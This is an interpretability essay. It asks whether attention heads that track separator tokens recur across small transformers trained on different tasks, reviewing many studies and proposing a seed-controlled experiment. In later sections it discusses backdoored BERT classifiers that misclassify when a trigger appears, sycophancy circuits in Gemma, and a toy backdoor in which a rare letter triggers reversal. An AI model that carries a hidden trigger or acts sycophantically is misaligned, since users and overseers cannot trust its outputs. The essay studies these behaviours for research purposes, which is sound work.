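With randomly drawn lists, neighbouring numbers in the sorted list were 4.7 apart on average, and the two heads learned to handle different ranges of numbers. Urdshals and Urdshals then removed lists with large gaps until the average gap was 2.2. One head now copied numbers across the whole range, while the other suppressed copying. When the average gap stayed roughly constant but the gaps were very uniform, one head did nearly all the sorting.

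These comparisons vary the training data, not the seed. They show that two models with the same task, format and separator can have heads with different roles. The roles also depended on training history. In one model, heads that had split the range switched to copying and suppression after further training on the lists with smaller gaps. Training it again on the original lists didn't reverse the change.

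A separator-attending head would also have been of little use to these models. Their training loss covered only the predictions of the sorted numbers, starting at SEP. The SEP token itself marks where to output the smallest number, and at each later position the correct output is the next larger number in the list. The model never has to distinguish input numbers from answer numbers, because its predictions within the input don't affect the loss.

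Chughtai and colleagues found even more variation between seeds in their networks for group operations. One of these operations was addition modulo 113. The networks represent each number as a rotation, and can choose from 56 rotation frequencies. The four seeds used these:

| Seed | Frequencies used |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16, 30, 56 |
| 2 | 43, 49, 52, 53 |
| 3 | 19, 25, 33, 56 |
| 4 | 11, 12, 18 |

Only frequency 56 appears twice. If each network's frequencies were random, the six pairs of seeds would share about 1.3 frequencies in total, so the overlap looks like chance. In each network, the listed frequencies accounted for 95–98% of the variation in the output scores.

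All 56 frequencies suit the task equally well. Because 113 is prime, multiplying every number by a constant (other than a multiple of 113) relabels the numbers without changing the rules of addition, and a suitable constant turns any frequency into any other. The starting weights therefore have to determine which frequencies a network uses. This example doesn't involve attention heads, but their roles could also depend on the starting weights if they can divide a job in several equivalent ways.

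### Bracket languages as a counterexample

The most serious challenge to the idea that attention patterns recur comes from a structure-tracking task. In a Dyck language, brackets of several types have to close in the right order, as in "( [ ] )". To predict which closing bracket may come next, a model has to identify the type of the last bracket still open.

The usual algorithm for this task keeps a stack, which is a list of the brackets still open. A head that followed this algorithm might attend to the last open bracket. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) found that typical second-layer attention patterns in two-layer transformers trained on the task did not match this stack-like pattern. The paper also proves that both stack-like and other patterns can solve the task.

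For example, suppose the first layer computes each bracket's nesting depth, and a head in the second layer attends evenly to all brackets. For each opening bracket, the head writes a direction that represents the bracket's type and depth, and for each closing bracket, it writes the opposite of the matching opening bracket's direction. After "( [ ]", the two square brackets cancel out, leaving only the round bracket's direction at a third of its strength. An MLP can use this direction to predict ")".

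A stack-like head would put all of its attention on "(" and write the same direction at full strength. Both heads supply the information the model needs, but over 50 tokens their attention patterns are no more similar than the causal-mask baseline. If one seed produced the first head and another produced the second, matching heads by attention pattern would miss that they do the same job.

The patterns that work still have something in common. The paper derives a condition, called perfect balance, on this kind of cancellation between matching brackets. Given certain restrictions on the first layer, a two-layer transformer can predict optimally at every length if and only if its second-layer attention meets this condition. Approximate balance is enough for sequences of limited length.

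Two models can do equally well on the lengths they trained on but differ on longer ones. Penalizing unbalanced attention during training improved the models' performance on longer sequences. Testing on longer sequences could reveal differences that accuracy on the training lengths does not show, although two models that do well on them may still have different attention patterns.

In *Do Attention Heads Compete or Cooperate during Counting?*, Zsámboki, Fraknói and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer with 16 heads to decide whether a sequence contains more 1s than 0s, ignoring any 2s. For about half of the heads, a linear classifier using only that head's output was right more than 98% of the time. For about 40% of the heads, its accuracy was close to chance.

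The successful heads gave similar attention to 0s and 1s and less than a tenth as much to 2s. Zsámboki and colleagues then set the attention to 2s to zero and varied the ratio of attention between 0s and 1s. All heads performed almost perfectly with any ratio between 0.1 and 10. The task therefore requires a head to ignore the 2s but allows a wide range of weightings for the 0s and 1s. Two successful heads could have noticeably different patterns for this reason alone.

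### What would force model A to track the separator

Whether model A develops a separator-attending head in every run therefore depends on whether it can solve the task another way. Small changes to its training data can create or remove such alternatives.

| Training set-up | What model A can do without attending to SEP |
|---|---|
| Every input has three letters | Tell from its position that the answer has begun |
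| Length varies, letters never repeat within an input, and only answer letters count towards the loss | Start the answer when it reads SEP, then continue by induction |
| Length varies, letters never repeat within an input, and every token counts | Infer that the answer has begun when a letter appears for the second time |
| Length varies, letters may repeat within an input, and every token counts | No equally simple alternative |

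Marking the boundary is most useful to model A in the last set-up. After "BOS a b a", it should spread its predictions over all letters and SEP, because a repeated letter no longer means that the answer has begun. After "BOS a b a SEP a", it should predict b. To tell these cases apart at the final a, the model needs information about the separator, which only attention can carry to that position.

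This makes it likely that every seed develops the function, but the evenly attending head described earlier can also provide it. That head's signal for SEP would be 1/8 of full strength with 8 visible tokens and 1/100 with 100. Because the weaker signal is harder to separate from noise, training on longer sequences should favour heads that concentrate on SEP.

A shortcut can also slow down the circuit we are looking for. Musat and colleagues proved this for two-layer attention-only models that can either memorise common pairs of tokens or use induction. Let $f_r$ be the share of queries with rare tokens, which the model can't memorise, and let $f_v$ be the share of the remaining queries where the memorised answer is wrong. Once the model has memorised the common pairs, the training signal for induction shrinks to approximately this fraction of its original size:

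$$f_r + (1-f_r)f_v$$

If both shares are 10%, this is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so induction gets only 19% of the training signal it would otherwise get. The theorem does not cover separators, but the same thing could happen in model A if most of its inputs had three letters. The model could learn to use position for those inputs, so only the other inputs would train it to attend to SEP. With some seeds, the head might then form late, or not before training ends.

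## Do the same heads recur when the trained behaviour changes?

No published study appears to have matched separator-attending heads across small transformers trained separately on different behaviours, including toy versions of deception, sycophancy and backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on unwanted behaviour). *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) found that three kinds of sycophancy share attention heads, but only within one model.

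*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that in BERT models with a backdoor, more heads focused on separators than on other kinds of tokens. When the trigger appeared in a text, most of the other heads shifted their attention to it, but only a small share of the separator heads did. This would fit a division between heads that track structure and heads that produce the trained behaviour. But much of BERT's attention to separators seems to have little effect, which may be why these heads were irrelevant to the backdoor. The counts also don't show whether a head in one model has a counterpart in another.

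The closest evidence comes from much simpler behaviours.

### Iteration heads

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, trained two-layer transformers on tasks in which the model writes its answer one step at a time. The model reads inputs $x_1, \dots, x_L$ and then writes states $s_1, \dots, s_L$. A successor function $F$ computes each state from the previous state and the next input:

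$$s_t = F(s_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad s_0 = 0$$

The three tasks differ only in $F$ and in which numbers can occur.

| Task | Successor function | Correct answer to the input 1 0 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Copying | $x_t$ | 1 0 1 |
| Parity | $s_{t-1} + x_t$ modulo 2 | 1 1 0 |
| Polynomial iteration | $s_{t-1}x_t + 1$ modulo 11 | 1 1 2 |

The sequences have the same format as the running example, with a token that names the task in place of BOS and an end-of-input token in place of SEP. If SEP is at position $s$, a model at position $i$ needs the input from position $i - s + 1$. Cabannes and colleagues worked out how two layers could find it:

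1. The layer 1 head attends to SEP and copies its positional encoding, the vector that represents position $s$.
2. The layer 1 MLP combines this with the encoding of the current position to represent $i - s + 1$.
3. The layer 2 head attends to that position and copies the input there.
4. The layer 2 MLP applies $F$ to this input and the previous state, which is the token the model has just written.

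In the parity task, for example, suppose the model has read "1 0 1 SEP" and written "1 1". SEP is at position 4 and the latest token is at position 6, so the model needs the input from position 6 − 4 + 1 = 3, which is 1. The previous state is also 1, so the next token should be 1 + 1 modulo 2, which is 0.

The head in layer 1 marks the boundary and also copies SEP's location, whereas the flag constructed earlier has the same value wherever SEP is. Neither head's role depends on $F$, so models trained on different tasks could use the same two heads.

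Cabannes and colleagues trained models with one head per layer on either copying alone or parity alone, and found both attention patterns in each case. For a given input length, the patterns hardly changed with the input digits, as expected of heads that track structure. Forcing the heads to follow the ideal patterns kept accuracy perfect. Removing the layer 1 head's attention to SEP, or the layer 2 head's attention to its target, reduced accuracy almost to chance.

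The layer 1 pattern is unlikely to be idle attention. The layer 2 head attended to the right position even though the input length varied, and only the single head in layer 1 could have carried SEP's location to the later positions in time for layer 2 to use it.

This is close to direct evidence, because the models were trained separately, behaved differently and developed the same attention patterns. But it doesn't test whether heads can be matched across models, because with one head per layer, each head has only one possible counterpart in the same layer. Cabannes and colleagues also compared attention maps with the pattern they expected, and didn't measure the similarity between models.

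The tasks also can't show that the separator-attending head is more widely shared than other heads. All three require reading the input from left to right, so the layer 2 head can be the same too. Reversal would be a better test. If model B were trained on reversal, it would need the letter from position $2s - 1 - i$, which gives positions 3, 2 and 1 when SEP is at position 4. It could use the same layer 1 head as model A, but the calculation after that head and the layer 2 attention pattern would have to differ.

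### When the same format leads to other circuits

Cabannes and colleagues measured how often the two patterns formed by training models with different embedding widths and maximum sequence lengths, then counting the attention weights above 0.5 in the expected places. On the polynomial task, the layer 1 head almost always attended to SEP. The exceptions were models trained only on very short sequences, which may have learned a separate solution for each length.

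The layer 2 head varied more, especially in narrow models, where representing $i - s + 1$ is harder. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the variation may come from the seed.

In some narrow models, the layer 1 head copied each token's predecessor while the model read the input, so every position held two inputs. This appears to be a workaround, because the layer 2 head then needed to attend only to every other position. Such a layer 1 head is a previous-token head before SEP and a separator-attending head after it. Its full attention pattern would therefore match that of an ordinary separator-attending head poorly, although the rows from SEP onwards could match well.

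Changing the task had a larger effect. Models trained on parity were more likely to learn a different circuit, and Cabannes and colleagues suggest this is because the order of the digits doesn't affect their sum. A model can add up the digits without stepping through them. Even a one-layer transformer learned to write correct parity sequences.

Input order matters in the polynomial task, where 1, 2, 3 leads to a final state of 10 and 1, 3, 2 leads to 9. This rules out many methods that don't read the inputs in order. Across 100 runs on parity, the score for the layer 2 pattern had a high standard deviation. Cabannes and colleagues did not report the layer 1 head's score for these runs, so it is unclear from their results how often the separator-attending head recurred.

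The trained behaviour can affect which heads develop even when the format stays the same. Two behaviours may both allow a model to use the separator, but a head is more likely to recur if the model has no easy alternative to the separator for either behaviour.

More heads complicate the comparison further. In a three-layer model with two heads per layer, Cabannes and colleagues found a similar circuit spread over several heads and layers. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) trained a two-layer model with four heads per layer. A single head in layer 1 handled most of the previous-token attention, while several heads in layer 2 shared the induction behaviour. If two models split the role of a separator-attending head among different numbers of heads, the experimenter would have to compare each group's combined output.

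### Reusing heads after a change of task

Cabannes and colleagues took a model trained on copying and fine-tuned only its layer 2 MLP on parity. It reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 epochs (passes through the training data). Both attention heads were unchanged from the copying model, so they were sufficient for parity, and only the successor function had to change. In other cases, that function was spread over the layer 2 MLP, the OV circuit of the layer 2 head and the unembedding.

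In another experiment, a model was trained on the polynomial task for 200 epochs and then switched to parity, which it learned within about 30 more epochs. Training on parity from the start took about 1,000 epochs.

These experiments show that heads from one behaviour can serve another, but not that separate training produces the same heads, because the transferred model inherited its heads. A model that learns parity from scratch has to develop its own and may form a different circuit.

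### A shared first layer with different second layers

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found layer 1 heads that stayed the same while layer 2 changed. They trained two-layer transformers on Markov chains, sequences in which the next state's probabilities depend only on the current state. Each chain had ten states and its own transition probabilities, and the number of different chains in the training data varied between runs.

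Networks trained on few chains memorised them. Such a network identifies which chain a sequence comes from and uses the stored probabilities for that chain. With many chains, networks instead learned to estimate the probabilities from the sequence itself, which also works for unfamiliar chains.

Both kinds of network need information about which state followed which, and in both, layer 1 attended to the previous state. In the generalising networks, layer 2 attended to the states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current state, as an induction head does. In the memorising networks, layer 2 instead spread its attention widely over the sequence, collecting evidence about which chain was present.

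At intermediate numbers of chains, a single network first generalised and then memorised. Layer 1 attended to the previous state throughout.

The shared head depended on what the solution required. Earlier in training, when the networks used simpler strategies based only on how often each state occurred, layer 1 spread its attention over the whole sequence instead of focusing on the previous state. By analogy, we should expect a separator-attending head to recur across behaviours that need the boundary, but we have no particular reason to expect it elsewhere.

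This is indirect evidence for the claim about models A and B. The sequences contain no separator, and every network was trained to predict the next state. Only the diversity of the data changed, and the method the network used changed with it.

Two behaviours may also need separators for different reasons. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) trained a three-layer transformer with three heads per layer on chains of items separated by commas. In layer 1, each comma attended to the two items before it and stored information about them. A head in a deeper layer then retrieved this information by attending to the commas.

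That deeper head and the layer 1 iteration head would both score highly for attention to separators, but the iteration head retrieves the separator's location, while the deeper head retrieves content that earlier attention stored there. Counting the heads that attend to separators in both models would therefore suggest a shared mechanism that may not exist. Comparing the two heads' outputs would distinguish them.

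### Models trained on different languages

*The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 small, an English model, with CPM, a Chinese model that has the same architecture but was trained independently on entirely different text. The task was to name the recipient in sentences such as "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to", where the answer is Mary. GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.5% of the time and CPM 84.5%.

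Patching the activations of individual heads showed that both models used nearly the same steps. Some heads detected the repeated name, others reduced the attention to it, and others copied the remaining name. However, GPT-2 had heads that lowered the scores of names they attended to, while CPM had a head that received information directly from the heads detecting the repeated name and lowered that name's score.

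The result supports weak universality, since separate training on different data led to similar solutions. However, Zhang, Yu and colleagues changed the vocabulary and kept the behaviour the same, so the result does not directly test the claim about models A and B, which share a vocabulary but differ in behaviour.

They also matched heads by role, which can make two models look more alike than comparing individual heads would. In Xu's ablations on the same kind of task, the groups of heads with the largest effect differed across three English models. The findings are compatible, because two models can contain the same roles but depend on them to different degrees. With only one model per language, we can't tell whether GPT-2 and CPM differ more than two English models with different seeds would.

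### Pretraining on formal languages

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, trained language models on bracket sequences before training them on English. The most useful sequences came from k-Shuffle Dyck, a language in which every opening bracket must eventually close but pairs may cross, as in "([{])}". A 1-billion-parameter model that began with these sequences needed 33% fewer training tokens in total to reach the same loss on English as one that didn't.

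To see whether the model reused its heads, researchers trained a smaller model on brackets and searched for the half of its heads that best preserved its performance. They then trained the full model on English, kept only the selected heads active, and replaced the output of every other head with its average.

The selected half of the heads performed better on English than the other half or random sets of the same size. It did not match the full model, so some heads outside the set also mattered. The selected half lost more accuracy on tests of word forms than on tests of syntax and meaning, so these heads seem to matter especially for structure.

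This is evidence that heads learned on one kind of structure can remain useful on another. It doesn't show that English alone would have produced them. Testing that would require training models only on English, from different starting weights, and looking for counterparts of the selected heads in those models.

Three other studies transferred only parts of a pretrained network. In one of them, *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025), researchers first trained models on data generated by simple rules. They then kept either the attention layers or the MLPs, randomly reinitialised the other weights and fine-tuned the model on another task. Transferring the attention layers helped most consistently, but for reversed addition, transferring the MLPs or the full model worked better.

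*Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found the same exception. In the most striking case, a model was pretrained to copy its input and then had to find an item in a long sequence. Transferring only the attention layers gave an accuracy 80 percentage points higher than transferring the full model, evidently because the MLPs had learned something that interfered with the new task.

The benefit extends to molecular data. *Procedural Pretraining for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) pretrained models on tasks that included two bracket languages and reversing a sequence. For these three tasks, much of the benefit for predicting molecular properties came from the attention layers, and transferring only the MLPs lost most of it. For one other pretraining task, neither the attention layers nor the MLPs were enough alone.

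Separator-attending heads may not explain these results, because attention-only transfer in the 2025 study replaced the token embeddings with random ones. A head that recognises a separator by its embedding would no longer find it, at least until fine-tuning gave the new separator a suitable embedding. Immediate transfer more likely involves attention patterns that depend little on token identity, or a starting point from which useful heads form quickly. None of the three studies matched individual heads across separately trained models.

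### Why a boundary head might form early

A head that attends to the separator might recur because it becomes useful before the two behaviours diverge. Detecting whether the answer has begun helps both model A and model B, even if they haven't yet learned the order of its letters.

As a rough calculation, suppose an input has three different letters from an alphabet of 26, and half of the model's predictions fall in the answer. Before SEP, the next token is equally likely to be any of the 26 letters or SEP. In the answer, a model with no information about order can give each of the three input letters a probability of one third.

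If the model has no other way to tell these situations apart, a boundary signal lowers its average loss by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is 0.74 bits per prediction. The gain is the same for A and B because copying and reversing produce the same letters in a different order. Learning that order then lowers the loss by up to $\log_2 3 = 1.58$ bits per answer letter, or 0.79 bits per prediction on average. Only this second gain requires the models to learn different rules.

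Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, studied how heads come to divide such work. In their task, the next token depends on several groups of earlier positions:

$$x_t \sim \text{softmax}\left(\sum_{k=1}^{h} A_k \sum_{i \in I(k)} \alpha_i\, x_{t-i}\right)$$

Here $x_{t-i}$ is the token $i$ positions back, $I(k)$ is a group of distances, and $\alpha_i$ is the relative weight of distance $i$ within its group. The matrix $A_k$ determines how tokens in the group affect the prediction, and a larger $A_k$ makes the group more important. In the main experiment, the three groups covered distances 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12, and the nearest tokens mattered most.

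A one-layer transformer with three heads began with even attention. All three heads then learned to attend to the most important group. Later, one head moved to the second group while the others compensated, and eventually each head had its own group. The model reached the same division even though other solutions would have produced the same predictions.

If separators behave like an important group, models A and B could both develop several separator-attending heads early in training, and some of these could later specialise in fetching letters. Comparing A at the early stage with B at the later one might then show a mismatch that further training would remove, so it would be sensible to compare the models at several points in training.

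The amount of training data could matter too. When Yüksel and colleagues used smaller training sets, the model went through fewer stages, and with 600 sequences it gave little attention to the least important group. A small training set could also leave a model without a boundary head if other patterns lowered its loss more.

The analogy is limited because the important positions in this task are always at fixed distances from the current token, whereas SEP's distance changes with every step, so a head has to recognise SEP itself. The order of importance is also built into the data. When the groups were equally important, the model learned one first by chance and then the other two together.

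For models A and B, the two gains of 0.74 and 0.79 bits are too close for us to predict from importance alone which comes first. We might still expect the boundary to come first, because fetching the right letter may depend on it, as in the iteration circuit. The theory doesn't cover such dependencies between layers. Its proofs concern a simplified regression problem with a single attention layer, independent inputs, one position per group and heads that start out nearly identical.

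### An experiment with ten models

To test the claim on its own, an experimenter could train model A with five seeds and model B with another five. All ten seeds should differ, because if an A model and a B model had the same starting weights, their heads might match only because they began as copies. Inputs should vary in length and may repeat letters, and every token should count towards the loss, so that neither model can easily use something else in place of the boundary.

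Ten models form 45 pairs. There are 10 pairs of A models and 10 pairs of B models, which makes 20 same-behaviour pairs, and 5 × 5 = 25 cross-behaviour pairs. The analysis would have four steps:

1. In each model, choose the head with the highest direct separator-attention score on one set of probes.
2. On new probes, compare the chosen heads in all 45 pairs, using only the rows from SEP onwards.
3. For the remaining heads, find the best matches in every pair on the first set of probes, and score them on the second.
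4. Average the scores separately for same-behaviour and cross-behaviour pairs.

Write $S$ for the average similarity in same-behaviour pairs and $C$ for that in cross-behaviour pairs. The quantity of interest is

$$T = (S_{\text{other}} - C_{\text{other}}) - (S_{\text{sep}} - C_{\text{sep}})$$

For example, suppose separator heads score .94 within a behaviour and .93 across behaviours, while other heads score .80 and .62. Then $T = .18 - .01 = .17$, because changing the behaviour barely affects the separator heads but changes the others substantially.

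| Separator heads | Other heads | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Match equally well in both sets of pairs | Match worse across behaviours | Supports the claim |
| Match equally well in both sets | Match equally well in both sets | The behaviours may differ in the MLPs or OV circuits, and separator heads are not special |
| Match worse across behaviours | Match worse across behaviours | The separator head may differ between behaviours or carry part of the behaviour |
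| Match poorly in both sets | Either result | Even the same behaviour does not reliably produce the same head |

The experimenter should define "equally well" before looking at the results, for example as a difference of at most .05. With only ten models, failing to detect a difference isn't evidence that there is none.

A high similarity could also come from the format itself, or from idle heads that attend to SEP in every model. One control is to train five more models on the same sequences as model A, but to output the previous token at every position. This task requires attention but does not depend on whether SEP has appeared. If these models' heads match A's separator heads as well as B's do, the match between A and B is not evidence of boundary tracking.

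To check that the heads do the same job, the experimenter would also have to ablate the chosen head in each of the ten models and see whether this causes structural errors in both behaviours.

The 45 pairs are not independent measurements, because each model appears in nine of them. If one A model lacked a separator head, it would lower 4 of the 20 same-behaviour scores and 5 of the 25 cross-behaviour scores. That is 20% of each group, so the two averages would tend to fall together. A test that treats the pairs as independent would still overstate the precision.

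The remedy is to shuffle the labels of whole models. There are 252 ways to label five of the ten models A and the rest B, but swapping the two labels leaves every pair in the same set, so only 126 divisions are distinct. The experimenter computes $T$ for each, and the p-value is the share of divisions in which $T$ is at least as large as in the real one. The smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or 0.8%. With four seeds per behaviour it would be 1/35, or 2.9%, and with three it would be 1/10, which is too large to pass the usual 5% threshold.

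The same design would work for a toy backdoor. Model A would always copy its input, while model B could reverse inputs that contain the letter z and copy the rest. If z is rare, most of B's training examples would be identical to A's, so a shared separator head would be less surprising than if B always reversed its input.

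## Where does the behaviour-specific computation sit?

If models A and B share a separator-attending head, something else must make one copy and the other reverse. In Cabannes and colleagues' iteration circuit, two heads find the right input and the layer 2 MLP applies the rule. That division works because all of their tasks use the input from left to right. Copying and reversing need different letters at most steps, and an MLP has no access to other positions. Once the layer 2 head has fetched the wrong letter, the MLP after it usually can't recover the right one, so the difference between A and B must arise before that MLP.

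### Places to look

When SEP is at position $s$, a model at position $i$ needs the letter at position $i-s+1$ to copy the sequence, or the letter at position $2s-1-i$ to reverse it. Suppose both models have a layer 1 head that attends to SEP and copies its position. The rest of the computation, which differs between copying and reversing, could happen in several places.

| Location | How it could separate copying from reversing |
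|---|---|
| Another head | The fetching head's QK circuit turns the same boundary information into different positions |
| The OV circuit of the separator-attending head | The head attends to SEP in both models, but writes $-s$ in A and $2s$ in B |
| An MLP | The layer 1 MLP combines $i$ and $s$ in a different way in each model |
| A direction in the residual stream | A component writes "copy" or "reverse" along this direction, and later components read it |

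A direction carries information but does no computation, so it can only partly explain where the behaviour-specific computation sits. It is most useful in a model that has learned several rules and has to track which one applies. A and B have each learned only one rule, so neither needs a direction to identify it.

### Six tasks in one small transformer

An early comparison comes from *Systematic Generalization and Emergent Structures in Transformers Trained on Structured Tasks* (Li and McClelland, 2022). Each item in a sequence had a shape, a colour and a texture, each with five possible values. The six tasks were to copy the sequence, reverse it, group it by shape, group it by colour, or sort it by all three features in either of two orders. An end-of-sequence token followed the input and started the answer, as SEP does in the running example.

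A transformer with one layer and one head could learn either copying or reversal. On sequences longer than any in training, it predicted the items' features with at least 99% accuracy. Each item came with a number, and the numbers rose through the input, so copying meant fetching the item with the next higher number and reversing meant fetching the one with the next lower number. Neither task required locating the separator. Since only attention can bring an item to the answer position, the rule for choosing the next item was probably in the head's QK circuit.

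Li and McClelland also trained two-layer models with one head per layer, some to sort by shape first and others to group by shape. In the sorting models, the first head attended to the remaining items with the current shape, and the second attended to the next item in the answer. The grouping models had similar attention maps. This is direct evidence that separately trained models with different behaviours can develop similar heads. But Li and McClelland judged the similarity by eye, each head had only one possible counterpart in its layer, and the two tasks share their first step.

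In the sorting models, attention to the end-of-sequence token rose towards the end of each shape group. Li and McClelland take this as a sign that the model processes the groups systematically. The token could also be receiving attention by default, since a head that attends to the remaining items of one shape has fewer targets as the group runs out.

The researchers then trained single models on all six tasks, with an initial token naming the task. One head per layer was no longer enough, and the best model had one head in layer 1 and four in layer 2. The researchers ablated each head in turn and found that most contributed to several tasks. One layer 2 head attended to the first item of the next group in all the grouping and sorting tasks. Another seemed redundant when the model received the correct answer so far, but it improved accuracy considerably when the model continued from its own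 output.

If the tasks share heads, the model still has to represent which task it is doing. After layer 1, its representations of the items clustered by whichever attribute the task put first, shape or colour. The task token changed what layer 1 wrote to the residual stream, so the same later heads could produce different answers.

Another test seems to support this, but it can't show how the model finds the next item in the answer. The model still did well on grouping and sorting when layer 1 could attend only to the task token and layer 2 only to that next item. However, removing attention to every other item left layer 2 with only the right item to read.

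The MLPs may also have had little capacity to store the rules. Each had 64 neurons for a residual stream with 192 dimensions, whereas a typical MLP has about four times as many neurons as stream dimensions. The six-task results are indirect evidence because all the tasks shared one set of weights.

### A circuit that takes its rule from the prompt

The clearest separation between structure and behaviour comes from *Circuit explained* by Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2026), who trained a small transformer with two encoder layers, two decoder layers and eight heads per layer. Each prompt defines some symbols and functions, and the model has to apply a function to new symbols. For example, if A means red, B means blue, D means pink and "B S D" produces "pink blue pink", the model has to work out what "A S B" produces.

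The heads solve this in three steps:

1. They compare the example's output with its inputs and record the order of positions, which is third, first, third.
2. They attach the positions in the question to the colours, so that red is first and blue is third.
3. One decoder head reads the next position from the recorded order, and another finds the colour attached to it. The answer is "blue red blue".

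Position and identity stay separate throughout, so the same heads can apply any such function to any symbols. The model answered 94% of 2,000 unseen problems correctly. To find the heads responsible, Tang and colleagues kept only one encoder head's contribution at a time and measured how well the final decoder head still attended to the right colour. They found the same circuit in a second model with different hyperparameters.

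None of these heads stores what the function S does, because the prompt supplies that information. The inputs to models A and B don't specify whether to copy or reverse, so the rule has to be in the weights. The study by Tang and colleagues shows that heads can route tokens without storing the rule when the rule arrives as input, but it doesn't show where training would put a fixed rule. It also analysed only the attention heads, because earlier work had found MLPs less relevant to this kind of task.

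### Tasks that share MLP blocks

In larger models, the components that different tasks share are mostly MLPs. If heads held the structure and MLPs held the behaviour, different tasks in one model should instead share heads and use different MLPs.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared six tasks in five language models. The tasks included addition, Boolean logic, naming the recipient and answering multiple-choice questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated the importance of every head and MLP block and kept the top 10%. They defined a task's circuit as the components kept in at least half of the examples.

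In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. MLP blocks make up about 4% of the model's components, so 17 components chosen at random would include fewer than one MLP block on average. One of the shared heads was an attention sink, which gave the beginning-of-text token 7.9 times as much attention as the body of the prompt. The other two attended to task-relevant tokens in every task.

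Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. Addition was the main exception. Ablating the components that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit eliminated 95% of addition accuracy, compared with 25% for the same test on the other tasks.

The result depends on how researchers estimate importance. With a second method, the difference between a task's own circuit and the others rose to 5.4 points. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (1 means identical, 0 means disjoint), lower than the 0.56 between the first method's circuits for two different tasks. Some of the shared core may therefore reflect what the first method tends to select.

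A study with a different design also found shared MLPs. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, compared tasks such as subject–verb agreement with tasks such as recalling capital cities. For each of ten tasks in five models, they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of connections between components that preserved 85% of the model's performance. Every circuit included every MLP block.

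The connections differed much more, with a median overlap of 0.11. Leaving out the connections common to all tasks lowered this only to 0.10. Hanna and colleagues also ran each circuit on the other tasks, where it typically recovered between 1% and 14% of normal performance, depending on the kinds of task. Evidently, two tasks can depend on the same blocks even when the circuit for one performs poorly on the other.

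Both studies compare tasks within one model, so they are indirect evidence about A and B. But they count against a simple division in which each behaviour has its own MLP blocks.

### How a shared block can hide separate neurons

An MLP block is a large unit. Suppose it has 8,000 neurons and two tasks each rely on 80 of them. If each set were chosen at random, the tasks would share fewer than one neuron on average. Their overlap would be complete when measured by block but about 0.5% when measured by neuron.

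Li and Subramani found this kind of specialisation when they repeated their analysis with individual MLP neurons. Ablating a task's own neurons lowered its accuracy by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's neurons did. The circuits for different tasks shared almost no neurons, except for a pair of tasks from the same benchmark.

Neurons distinguish tasks better than heads and MLP blocks do, but a fixed set of neurons describes a task less completely because the neurons that matter vary from one example to the next. A task's neuron-level circuit typically covered only 3.9% of the neurons that mattered for a given example, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLP blocks.

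The analysis did not divide attention heads in the same way. Treating a head as one unit can also obscure separate functions, as with the line-width head in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which wrote unrelated information in different directions.

Counting shared components is even less informative in models as small as A and B, which have eight heads and two MLPs each. If each model needs its two MLPs and three of its heads, and only one of those three heads has a counterpart in the other model, they share three of seven distinct components, or 43%. Without the MLPs, they share one of five, or 20%. Neuron numbers are as arbitrary as head numbers, so an experimenter would also have to match the neurons of A and B before measuring their overlap.

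### Behaviours that draw on the same heads

The same problem arises with behaviours that matter for safety. *Gotta Catch them all* studied sycophancy in the language model Gemma-2-9B-it, using different system prompts to make it agree with users out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. Of the 96 attention heads tested, 26 mattered more for the warm mode than for the other two, and none was specific to either of the others. In these results, the three modes largely share the same heads, although the abstract refers to distinct attention circuitry.

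The residual stream separated the three modes much more clearly. From layer 14 onwards, a linear classifier identified the mode perfectly, while a classifier given only the model's replies was right 58% of the time. Adding a few directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the change in behaviour for the approval-seeking mode, 86% for the warm mode and 40% for the conflict-avoiding mode. Removing the same directions from a sycophantic run changed little. The directions can evidently help produce the behaviour, but the model doesn't depend on them to produce it.

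The classifier may also be detecting the system prompt rather than a mechanism for sycophancy. It still identified the mode 97% of the time without those prompts, but the situations that induced the modes were worded differently, so it may have been detecting the wording. As in Tang and colleagues' model, the behaviours came from the prompt, so the study doesn't show where separate training would store them.

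Heads can also look specific to a behaviour because researchers searched for them using only that behaviour. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, examined contextual entrainment, the tendency of language models to repeat earlier tokens, even irrelevant ones. For example, after "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", a model gives "Tokyo" a higher probability than it would without the first sentence.

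They searched Llama-3.1-8B for heads whose removal reduced this effect, using 19 relations, such as country and capital. Their measure is 1 when removing a set of heads fully restores the correct answer's lead over the distractor. Sets of 80 heads found with a single relation scored 1.40 on that relation, and a set found with a mixture of relations scored 1.46. Heads that the single-relation searches rarely found scored only 0.08.

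A search on one relation returns many heads that also serve other relations. Still, each set of heads worked best on the relation used to find it, and slightly better on related relations than on unrelated ones. If a head in model A was found using only copying, it would be premature to call it a copying head before testing its match in model B.

### Separator heads in backdoored classifiers

Backdoored classifiers seem at first to support the division between structure and behaviour. In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) trained BERT models to judge whether reviews were positive or negative. Some of the models also learned to give the wrong answer when a trigger appeared.

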